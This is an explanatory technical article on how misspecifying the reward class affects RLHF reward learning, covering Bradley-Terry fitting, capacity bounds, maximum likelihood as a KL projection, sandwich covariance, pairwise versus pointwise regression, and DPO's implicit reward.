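# The cost of restricting the reward class when learning from human preferences

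## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why the reward class is kept small

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, most often language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one on a scale. A learning algorithm uses many of these comparisons to build a reward function, which assigns a number to every combination of prompt and response. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high numbers.

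The algorithm searches only a limited set of functions, the reward class, which its designers fix beforehand by choosing the features, the architecture and the parameters to train. Learning with a small class takes fewer comparisons because there are fewer candidates to tell apart. But the class may not contain the true reward $r^*$, the function that generated the comparisons, and then no amount of data will produce it. Much of the theory of learning from preferences assumes that $r^*$ belongs to the class. This assumption is called realizability, and its failure is called misspecification.

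### From choices to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

The most widely used link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For a prompt $x$ and responses $a$ and $b$, the probability that an annotator prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

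Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and by 3, 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of them, and comparisons can't reveal such a constant. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the formula as a case of a random utility model, in which the annotator perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the sigmoid $\sigma$. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey the model's theory and its uses in sport, psychometrics and machine learning.

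The algorithm fits a reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the member of the class under which the recorded choices are most probable. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$ over the $n$ comparisons. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, and the class leaves that gap free, the fitted gap is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. Each pair's gradient is weighted by one minus the probability that the current reward gives to the recorded choice, so pairs whose recorded choice the reward already predicts with confidence have little effect. When $r^*$ lies outside the class, the fit approaches the best-fit reward as data accumulate. The best-fit reward is the member of the class with the lowest expected loss, a kind of projection of $r^*$ onto the class.

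A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt, and a language model is one. Given a fitted reward $\hat r$, the last stage of training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference policy, is usually the language model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on $\hat r$ instead of $r^*$. Some authors subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing regret.

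### What a larger class costs

The most permissive class would give every response its own free score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains why this works for ranking chatbots but fails for reward learning. The chatbot leaderboard it cites covered 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so there are $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. Estimating $N$ free scores requires, even in theory, at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. Free scores also provide no way to score a response that nobody has compared. The reward therefore has to be a function of features that responses share, and the designer has to choose which functions to allow.

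The amount of data needed is simplest to work out for a class of $N$ candidate rewards with values between 0 and 1, one of which is $r^*$. A false candidate can be selected only if it makes the recorded choices at least as probable as $r^*$ does. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two predicted probabilities on pair $i$. Applying Markov's inequality to the square root of the likelihood ratio shows that this happens with probability at most $\exp(-\tfrac12\sum_i \Delta_i^2)$. Allowing each of the $N$ candidates a failure probability of $\delta/N$ keeps the total below $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected reward satisfies $\sum_i\Delta_i^2 \le 2\log(N/\delta)$.

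Errors in probability convert into errors in reward. For gaps between −1 and 1 the sigmoid's slope is at least 0.197, so an error in the gap is at most about 5.1 times the error in the probability. Squaring gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\big(\hat r(x_i,a_i)-\hat r(x_i,b_i)\big) - \big(r^*(x_i,a_i)-r^*(x_i,b_i)\big)\Big]^2 \le 52\,\log(N/\delta).$$

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, state this bound with the constant $2e$, about 5.4, instead of 52. Their proof can't establish that constant because it multiplies squared errors by $2e$ instead of $(2e)^2$. The factor on the squared errors must be at least 16, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Correcting the error doesn't change the bound's dependence on $N$ and $\delta$.

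With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound allows a root-mean-square gap error of about 0.23. With a million candidates, this rises only to about 0.29, because the bound depends on the number of candidates $N$ only through its logarithm. The same inequality justifies confidence sets, which keep every candidate whose likelihood is close to the maximum. Wu and colleagues also bound the number of comparisons needed to bring regret, net of the KL penalty, below a target. Their bound is proportional to $\log(N/\delta)$ divided by the target, multiplied by one factor for how well the data cover the reference policy's responses and another that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

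The quantity $\log N$ is a capacity term, the part of an error bound that grows with the class and shrinks relative to $n$ as data arrive. Infinite classes need other measures:

- For a class with $d$ free parameters the usual capacity term is $d/n$, sometimes with a logarithm attached.
- A covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them. Its logarithm replaces $\log N$, as in the confidence sets that Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, build for preferences between whole trajectories.
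- A bracketing number counts pairs of functions, a lower and an upper one a small distance apart, such that every member fits between some pair. Proofs about likelihoods often use it because the upper function caps the likelihood of everything beneath it.

For large networks these measures can be useless. A reward model with 350 million parameters and 100,000 comparisons has $d/n = 3{,}500$, when this ratio should be well below 1. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to existing bounds partly because nobody can compute them for a class of unknown complexity. Their alternative does not restrict the complexity of the class and relies on a linear approximation around the learned parameters.

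### How designers narrow the class

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the typical reward model is a pretrained language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by a linear map from the final hidden state to a single number. If training adjusts only that map and leaves the language model frozen, the reward class is the set of linear functions of fixed features. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the class has 4,096 parameters, and fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features.

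As a compromise, low-rank adapters freeze each large weight matrix $W$ and learn a correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ trainable numbers, 256 times fewer than the 16.8 million in $W$. The reward can now depend on the text in ways the frozen features didn't allow, but only through corrections of rank 8 or less.

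A third option is to train every parameter of a smaller model. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives reward model sizes from 350 million parameters to a 70-billion-parameter backbone, and reports that larger reward models usually generalise better.

Each of these choices is meant to save memory and compute as well as data, because policy training runs the reward model on every response it samples. A class kept small to save memory and compute stays small even when more comparisons are available.

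### Approximation error, and a different fault

Approximation error measures how far the truth lies from the class. In its uniform form it is

$$\varepsilon = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \min_{b}\ \max_{x,y}\ \big|r^*(x,y) - f(x,y) - b(x)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class and $b(x)$ is any constant added per prompt. The mean-square form replaces the maximum with an average of the squared difference over the prompts and responses in the data. The two can be far apart. Take a class with a single member, equal to $r^*$ except on one response per prompt, which it scores a full point too high and which makes up 1% of the data. After the most favourable shift $b(x)$ the mean-square error is 0.0099, while the uniform error is 0.5. A policy trained on this reward will move towards exactly the response that the average almost ignores.

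Allowing for $b(x)$ matters in practice. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a mean-square error without this allowance, for learners that observe numerical rewards. They suppose that $r^*$ equals a class member plus an unknown term that depends only on the prompt. Regression on the rewards themselves then incurs error because the class cannot express that term, and their error bound for finite classes retains the approximation error. Regression on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt cancels the term and removes the approximation error. The term also cancels automatically in comparison data.

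All of this assumes the sigmoid, which can also be wrong. According to Sun and colleagues, the sigmoid presupposes that every response has a fixed utility, that an annotator compares the two utilities after adding personal biases, and that the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives the Thurstone model, which is older than Bradley-Terry. The two models are hard to tell apart at moderate odds. If annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ 70% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they prefer $a$ to $c$ 84.5% of the time, and Thurstone predicts 85.3%. If both figures are 90%, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%, so the implied odds differ by more than a factor of two.

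Suppose instead that annotators prefer $a$ to $c$ only 70% of the time. Then no reward function fits all three rates under either model, so a larger class doesn't help. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a constructed example of this with four responses in two groups. On pairs that mix the groups, the true preferences favour one group, measured in log-odds, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives that group the lower average reward, even with unlimited data.

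The two faults can look alike in data. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tennis players who have fixed strengths of 1, 0 and −1, and an age effect that adds 3 points at 25 and nothing at 20 or 30. The strongest player beats the middle one when both are 25. The middle one at 25 beats the weakest at 20, and the weakest at 25 beats the strongest at 30. A model that takes age as an input fits all three results with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. If each player has only one score, the results form a cycle and seem to need a new theory of choice. Apparent inconsistency among annotators may therefore be a sign of missing features, and ruling that out requires trying a richer class first.

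### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose that the excess loss of a fitted reward, meaning its expected log-loss minus that of $r^*$, is

$$\frac{1}{d^2} + \frac{d}{2n}$$

for a class with $d$ parameters. The term $d/(2n)$ is the classical large-sample cost of estimating $d$ parameters by maximum likelihood. The term $1/d^2$ is an assumption about how quickly extra parameters bring the class closer to the truth. Setting the derivative to zero gives $d^3 = 4n$, so the best $d$ is 20 with 2,000 comparisons and 100 with 250,000.

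| Parameters $d$ | Excess loss at $n$ = 2,000 | Excess loss at $n$ = 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0413 | 0.0400 |
| 20 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.0251 | 0.0003 |
| 500 | 0.1250 | 0.0010 |

With 2,000 comparisons, the 100-parameter class has more than three times the loss of the 20-parameter class. With 250,000, the order reverses, and the 20-parameter class has more than eight times the attainable loss. Almost all of its loss is then approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. The 5-parameter class barely improves between 2,000 and 250,000 comparisons.

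The exact numbers depend on the assumed $1/d^2$ rate. If extra parameters helped more slowly, the best class would be larger at both sample sizes and the loss would fall more slowly with $n$. Nobody knows in advance how quickly extra parameters will help on a real preference dataset, so designers choose the class size by held-out accuracy or by budget.

### Bounds for deep networks

For neural networks there are theorems about how fast the approximation error falls, provided that $r^*$ is smooth. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, combine them with a capacity bound. Let $\ell(r)$ be the expected log-likelihood of a reward and $\hat\ell(r)$ its average over the $n$ comparisons. They begin with

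$$\ell(r^*) - \ell(\hat r) \;\le\; 2\sup_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\big|\ell(r)-\hat\ell(r)\big| \;+\; \inf_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\big[\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)\big].$$

The supremum is the stochastic error, the most that random sampling can distort the likelihood of any network in the class. Luo and colleagues' bound on it grows with the size of the network. The infimum is the approximation error, measured in likelihood, and their bound on it shrinks with size. The number of parameters rises with the square of a network's width but only linearly with its depth, so they hold the width fixed and let the depth grow with $n$ at the rate that balances the two errors. If the reward takes $k$ inputs and has smoothness $s$ (roughly, $s$ bounded derivatives), the squared error of the fitted reward is then at most of order $n^{-s/(k+2s)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

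This rate is slow: with 10 inputs and $s = 2$ it is $n^{-1/7}$, so halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. With the 4,096 features of a language model's hidden state, it would take $2^{2050}$ times as many. For the bound to be useful for language models, the reward or the responses would have to vary along far fewer directions than there are features. The theorem also assumes a fixed, finite set of responses, each appearing in a non-negligible share of the comparisons, and open-ended text doesn't fit these assumptions.

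Luo and colleagues then use the reward error to bound the regret of a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response. In general, they bound regret by the cube root of the squared error. A direct argument improves this to the square root, since a wrong pick adds regret of at most the sum of the errors on the two responses involved. If the best response rarely wins its comparisons by a slim margin, the exponent rises, and in the limit regret falls as fast as the squared error.

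Their experiment shows the effects of both errors. They generated 16,384 training comparisons from a known reward built from sine functions of 10 inputs, with two possible responses, and trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13, repeating each configuration 50 times. Regret fell at first as the networks grew, then rose once stochastic error dominated. It was close to its minimum across a wide range of intermediate sizes, so the exact size did not matter much. The pattern was the same under the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone choice models. The data were synthetic, and the experiment did not involve a language model.

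This rate could be improved. In *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, the exponent for the squared error is twice as large as in the 2025 paper, and the resulting rate matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, with 10 inputs and $s=2$, halving the network's part of the error bound takes about 11 times the data. However, the setting is different, with a fixed list of items that each have their own score, plus a smooth effect of context. Both results also apply to the network with the highest likelihood in its class, which gradient training may not reach.

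Sun and colleagues proved a similar bound on the error in predicted choice probabilities for networks that take a fixed embedding of the prompt and response as input. The bound holds only if training gets close enough to the best fit. The error goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows, but only because they assume that $r^*$ is a function of the embedding. If the embedding omits a detail that annotators responded to, the approximation error stays above zero however large the network is.

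## A linear score on frozen features

When training freezes the language model and adjusts only the final linear map, the reward is $r_\theta(x,a) = \theta^\top\phi(x,a)$, where $\phi(x,a)$ is the vector of $d$ features for response $a$ to prompt $x$ and $\theta$ is the weight vector. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that a score built on a pretrained model can inherit signals from it that are unrelated to why people preferred a response. This reward class is simple enough that we can work out by hand what happens when the true reward lies outside it.

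### When the true reward is linear

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this class on the assumption that it contains the true reward, so that $r^* = \theta^{*\top}\phi$ for some $\theta^*$. Let $\Delta\phi_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features in comparison $i$, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\Delta\phi_i\Delta\phi_i^\top$. If the differences span every direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

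$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\le\; \frac{c}{s}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant and $s$ is the sigmoid's slope at the largest reward gap the class allows. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted gaps over the recorded pairs, and it goes to zero as comparisons accumulate. The slope can make the bound loose. If gaps can reach 3, $s$ is about 0.045, which multiplies the bound by 22.

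Accurate gaps on the recorded pairs don't guarantee a good choice of response, even in this favourable case. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that picks the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however large $n$ is. The regret comes from responses that the data rarely contain. Their remedy is a pessimistic method that keeps a confidence set of weights around $\hat\theta$ and values each policy by its lowest reward under any weights in the set. In the same problem, the pessimistic policy's regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

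Later work differs from this analysis mainly by allowing nonlinear rewards, and it often still assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. Chen and colleagues make this assumption, called realizability, although they also point out that limiting a class's complexity can leave the true reward outside it.

### Maximum likelihood as a projection

Suppose now that no $\theta$ reproduces $r^*$. Let $\mu$ be the comparison distribution, meaning how often each prompt and pair of responses reaches an annotator. For one pair, let $p = \sigma(r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,b))$ be the true probability that the annotator prefers $a$, and let $q_\theta$ be the probability under the model. The log loss is $-\log q_\theta$ with probability $p$ and $-\log(1-q_\theta)$ otherwise. Adding and subtracting the same terms in $p$ splits its expected value in two:

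$$-p\log q_\theta-(1-p)\log(1-q_\theta) = \underbrace{-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{h(p)} + \underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q_\theta}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q_\theta}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)}.$$

The first part is the entropy of the annotator's choice, and the second is the KL divergence from the modelled choice to the true one. Averaging over the comparison distribution gives

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[h(p)] + \mathbb{E}_\mu[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)].$$

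The entropy term doesn't depend on $\theta$ and the KL term is never negative, so no reward can have a loss below $\mathbb{E}_\mu[h(p)]$. The true reward $r^*$ attains this minimum, and the excess loss of any other reward is its average KL divergence. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same decomposition to explain reward learning. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the weights $\bar\theta$ that minimise this average, so it projects the truth onto the class, with each pair weighted by how often annotators see it. The derivation doesn't require a linear reward, so it also applies to rewards implied by a language model's own probabilities.

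Halbert White (1982) proves the general theorem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. Under regularity conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate from a wrong model still converges to the member of the model closest to the truth in KL divergence. White credits Berk and Huber with first studying whether such a limit exists. Vuong, in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, extends the results to conditional likelihoods. Comparisons need a conditional likelihood because the model predicts the choice given the pair, not how pairs arise. For a linear score the loss is also convex, so $\bar\theta$ is unique whenever the feature differences span every direction.

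Setting the gradient of $L$ to zero describes the limit more concretely:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(p-q_{\bar\theta})\,\Delta\phi\big] = 0.$$

The model can be badly wrong about individual pairs as long as the errors cancel when weighted by the feature differences. On a chatbot leaderboard, where each chatbot has its own free score, this condition means that every chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured the errors that remain on particular match-ups, using 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted scores implied, and votes between models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive.

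When $q$ is close to $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is approximately $\tfrac12 p(1-p)$ times the squared error in the reward gap. Maximum likelihood therefore behaves like least squares with less weight on lopsided pairs. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at even odds to 0.045 at a reward gap of 3. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) instead defines scores by an unweighted least-squares fit to the log-odds of every pair, so the target doesn't change when some pairs are compared more often. This requires an estimate of the log-odds for every pair, including pairs that annotators rarely saw.

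### Three responses and one feature

Suppose three answers to a question contain 0, 1 and 2 worked examples. One example helps readers a lot and a second makes the answer too long, so the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1. The only feature is the number of examples, and the model's score is $\theta$ times that number. The model can rank answers with more examples higher or lower, but it can't rank the answer with one example above both others.

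If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the condition above becomes

$$\sigma(2)+\sigma(-1)+2\sigma(1) = 2\sigma(\theta)+2\sigma(2\theta),$$

which gives $\theta \approx 0.43$. The policy then picks the answer with two examples and has a regret of 1. If annotators compare only the answers with one and two examples, the condition is $\sigma(\theta)=\sigma(-1)$, so $\theta=-1$. The policy then picks the answer with no examples, which has the lowest true reward, and the regret is 2.

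| Pairs compared | Fitted $\theta$ | Examples in chosen answer | Regret | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.43 | 2 | 1 | 0.141 |
| 0 against 1 only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 against 2 only | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 against 2 in 80%, the others 10% each | −0.31 | 0 | 2 | 0.117 |
| 1 against 2 only | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last column is the average KL divergence on the pairs that annotators compared. In the bottom row, the model predicts every recorded choice as well as $r^*$ does, so testing on held-out data from the same source would reveal no fault, yet the policy makes the worst possible choice. The fit in the fourth row has a lower excess loss than the fit to uniform comparisons, but twice the regret. The sign of $\theta$ flips once comparisons of one example against two exceed about 65% of the data, if the other two pairs split the rest equally.

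The member of the class that is uniformly closest to $r^*$ has $\theta=0.5$. After a shift of 0.75, it misses each of the three rewards by 0.75, so the approximation error is $\varepsilon=0.75$. Acting on the uniformly closest member can never lose more than $2\varepsilon$, because the regret of a wrong pick is at most the sum of the errors on the two responses involved. The bound is 1.5 in this example, and acting on $\theta=0.5$ has a regret of 1, the lowest that any $\theta$ can achieve. The projection in the bottom row has a regret of 2, so maximum likelihood can exceed the $2\varepsilon$ bound. This is possible because maximum likelihood minimises an average over the compared pairs, while $\varepsilon$ is a worst case over all responses.

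Pessimism doesn't help in the bottom row. There is only one weight, and every comparison between an answer with one example and an answer with two gives information about it, so by the standards of the linear analysis the data cover the answer with no examples well. The confidence set shrinks around −1, and the pessimistic policy also chooses the answer with no examples.

Adding the square of the feature removes the approximation error. With weights of 3.5 on the number of examples and −1.5 on its square, the rewards are exactly 0, 2 and 1, and uniform comparisons recover these weights. The richer class doesn't help if the data only compare one example against two, because those comparisons establish only that $\theta_1+3\theta_2=-1$, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy. With a slight penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, the fitted weights are roughly −0.1 and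 −0.3, and the policy again picks the answer with no examples.

Another remedy keeps the reward class and reweights the data. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, explain that the best fit of a misspecified regression model may differ between two distributions of inputs, while that of a correct model is the same under both. Importance weighting multiplies each observation's loss by the ratio of its inputs' frequency in the target distribution to their frequency in the data. In the fourth row of the table, weights of 0.42 on the common pair and 3.33 on the rare ones bring $\theta$ back to 0.43. The variance is then about 2.6 times what the same number of uniform comparisons would give, because the estimate relies heavily on a fifth of the data. Weights can't help in the bottom row, because two of the pairs never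 occur, and Kato and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. When the weights have to be estimated, their method adds a separate prediction of the outcomes and remains consistent if either the weights or the predictions are estimated consistently.

### The sandwich covariance

With finite data, $\hat\theta$ varies around $\bar\theta$, and a wrong model also changes the formula for how much. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, write $q$ for $q_{\bar\theta}$, and define

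$$H = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[q(1-q)\,\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top\big], \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(y-q)^2\,\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top\big].$$

$H$ is the curvature of the loss at $\bar\theta$, and $J$ is the variance of the gradient from a single comparison. Expanding the gradient around $\bar\theta$ gives $\hat\theta-\bar\theta \approx H^{-1}\tfrac1n\sum_i (y_i-q_i)\Delta\phi_i$, and so, for independent comparisons,

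$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\bar\theta)\;\to\;\mathcal N\big(0,\;H^{-1}JH^{-1}\big).$$

This is the sandwich covariance, with $J$ between two copies of $H^{-1}$. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the one-parameter version. If the model is correct, $(y-q)^2$ has expected value $q(1-q)$ for each pair, so $J=H$ and the formula reduces to the usual $H^{-1}$. Otherwise the usual covariance can be wrong, and White shows that the standard Wald, Lagrange multiplier and likelihood ratio tests are invalid.

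The direction of the error depends on where the model fails. A little algebra gives

$$J-H = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(p-q)(1-2q)\,\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top\big].$$

If the model is overconfident on pairs with very different features, their contribution is positive and the usual error bars tend to be too narrow. In the example with uniform comparisons, the two formulas nearly agree, with $H=0.439$ and $J=0.427$. For 1,000 comparisons, both give a standard error of about 0.047 and a 95% interval for $\theta$ from roughly 0.33 to 0.52. Every value in that interval leads to the same wrong choice. The sandwich formula corrects the width of the interval around $\bar\theta$ but does not change how far $\bar\theta$ is from describing the truth.

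The near-agreement also weakens White's information matrix tests for misspecification, which compare estimates of $H$ and $J$. In the example, $H$ and $J$ differ by less than 3%, even though the model predicts that 60% of annotators prefer two examples to one and only 27% do. Comparing predicted and observed frequencies for each pair would reveal the misspecification much sooner, provided that annotators see each pair often enough.

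Dependence between votes may affect error bars more than a wrong reward class does. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a platform that rates AI agents by votes, uses a sandwich estimator that groups votes by judge, because each person casts many votes with the same leanings. Zhu and colleagues find a sandwich covariance even when the reward class is correct. If an annotator ranks $K$ responses and the algorithm treats the ranking as $K(K-1)/2$ separate comparisons, the estimate still converges to $\theta^*$, but the usual covariance doesn't apply because those comparisons aren't independent.

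### Errors that comparisons forgive

Omitting the squared feature hurts the fit to comparison data because it changes the score gaps between answers to the same question. An error that shifts the scores of all answers to a question equally doesn't affect comparisons, but it can ruin a fit to individual scores.

Suppose people rate two answers to an easy problem and two to a hard one. On the easy problem, an answer with no steps of working scores 6 and an answer with one step scores 7. On the hard problem, an answer with two steps scores 2 and an answer with three steps scores 3. An extra step adds one point on either problem, but answers to the hard problem score lower overall. The best straight line through all four scores has a slope of −1.4, so a policy trained on it picks the answer with fewer steps and loses a point on each problem. Regressing the difference in score between two answers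 to the same problem on their difference in steps gives the correct slope of 1.

Lee and colleagues compare the two methods in general. They draw $N_x$ prompts independently, sample $N_a$ responses to each from a reference policy, and observe a noisy numerical reward for every response, which gives $N=N_xN_a$ rewards. The true reward is again a member of the class plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt, so the uniform approximation error is zero. Their mean-square approximation error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ms}}$, counts the prompt-only term as error and is 1.8 in the example with four scores.

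They measure the squared error of the fitted reward after subtracting its average over the responses to each prompt, since only differences within a prompt affect the choice of response. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of any function in the class, $R$ the largest possible observed reward and $v$ the noise variance. For a finite class $\mathcal F$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, regression on individual scores has an error of at most

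$$2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ms}}+\left(\frac{22M^2+4MR}{N_x}+\frac{18v}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

and regression on differences, which needs at least two responses per prompt, has an error of at most

$$\frac83\left(\frac{7M^2}{N_x}+\frac{12v+8MR}{N}\right)\log\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

Only the first bound has a term that more data cannot shrink. The $MR$ term also falls faster in the second bound, because it shrinks with the total number of rewards instead of the number of prompts. This helps when differences between prompts make $R$ much larger than $M$. An upper bound can stay above zero even if the error vanishes, so Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which regression on scores has constant regret regardless of the number of prompts. On the same data, the probability that regression on differences finds the optimal policy approaches one exponentially fast.

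For linear scores, differencing can cost precision. Omitting constants and logarithms, the two bounds are

$$\text{scores: } \varepsilon_{\mathrm{ms}}+m+\frac{vd}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2d}{N^2}, \qquad \text{differences: } \frac{vd_c}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_c^2d_c}{N^2}.$$

The term $m$ collects further effects of the misfit, which vanish as the number of prompts grows, and $d_c\le d$ is the number of directions in which responses to the same prompt differ. The factors $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_c$ measure how extreme the largest feature vector, or the largest difference between two of them, is relative to the typical one. If a single feature equals 2 for 1% of responses and 1 for the rest, $\alpha_0^2$ is about 3.9, but $\alpha_c^2$ is about 50 because only 2% of pairs contain two different values. Regression on differences gets information only from those pairs, while regression on scores uses every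 response. Other feature distributions reverse the order, so neither method is better for every linear class.

In a simulation, Lee and colleagues generated 200 prompts with eight responses each, and made the true value depend on a characteristic that rarely varied among responses to the same prompt. At one setting, 2% of responses had the less common value of that characteristic, and differences within prompts accounted for less than 8% of the signal. With no prompt-only term, regression on scores had the lower regret, by 0.004. Regression on differences had the lower regret by 0.019 when the size of that term was 0.5, and by 0.249 when it was 2. A mixture of the two methods, chosen by cross-validation on held-out differences, performed nearly as well as the better one, except when the less common value never appeared.

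Someone with only comparisons can't make this choice, and loses the information in absolute scores whether or not there was a prompt-only term to cancel. Such a term cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues note that their linear analysis extends to pairs drawn from different prompts, but a prompt-only term that the class omits would then remain in the gap.

In their language-model experiment, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from seven datasets and generated 1,000 responses to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They represented each response by the average of the model's final hidden states, a vector of 3,072 numbers, and fitted linear scores with a penalty on large weights. The numerical rewards came from three existing reward models, each used separately. They trained on 800 prompts, with 2 to 512 labelled responses each,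 then used the fitted scores to pick the best of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts. With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, regression on differences had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

These gains are consistent with the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate their cause. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the rewards of language-model responses are a linear score plus a prompt-only term, and whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss used with human choices. The rewards came from other models instead of people, and each prompt had 64 labelled responses, compared with two in a typical preference dataset.

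## Rewards implied by a language model's own probabilities

A linear score on frozen features still needs a model used only to score responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no such model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons and uses the change in the model's own probabilities as the reward.

The method starts from the KL-penalised objective in the last stage of RLHF. If the policy can take any form at all, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

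$$\pi(a\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. What remains is the implicit reward

$$r_\theta(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)},$$

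where $\theta$ now stands for all the trainable parameters of the language model. DPO puts $r_\theta$ into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts $\theta$ to minimise it. With $\beta=1$, an implicit reward gap of 1 between two responses means that training has multiplied their odds by $e$, about 2.7. With $\beta=0.1$, the same gap takes a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

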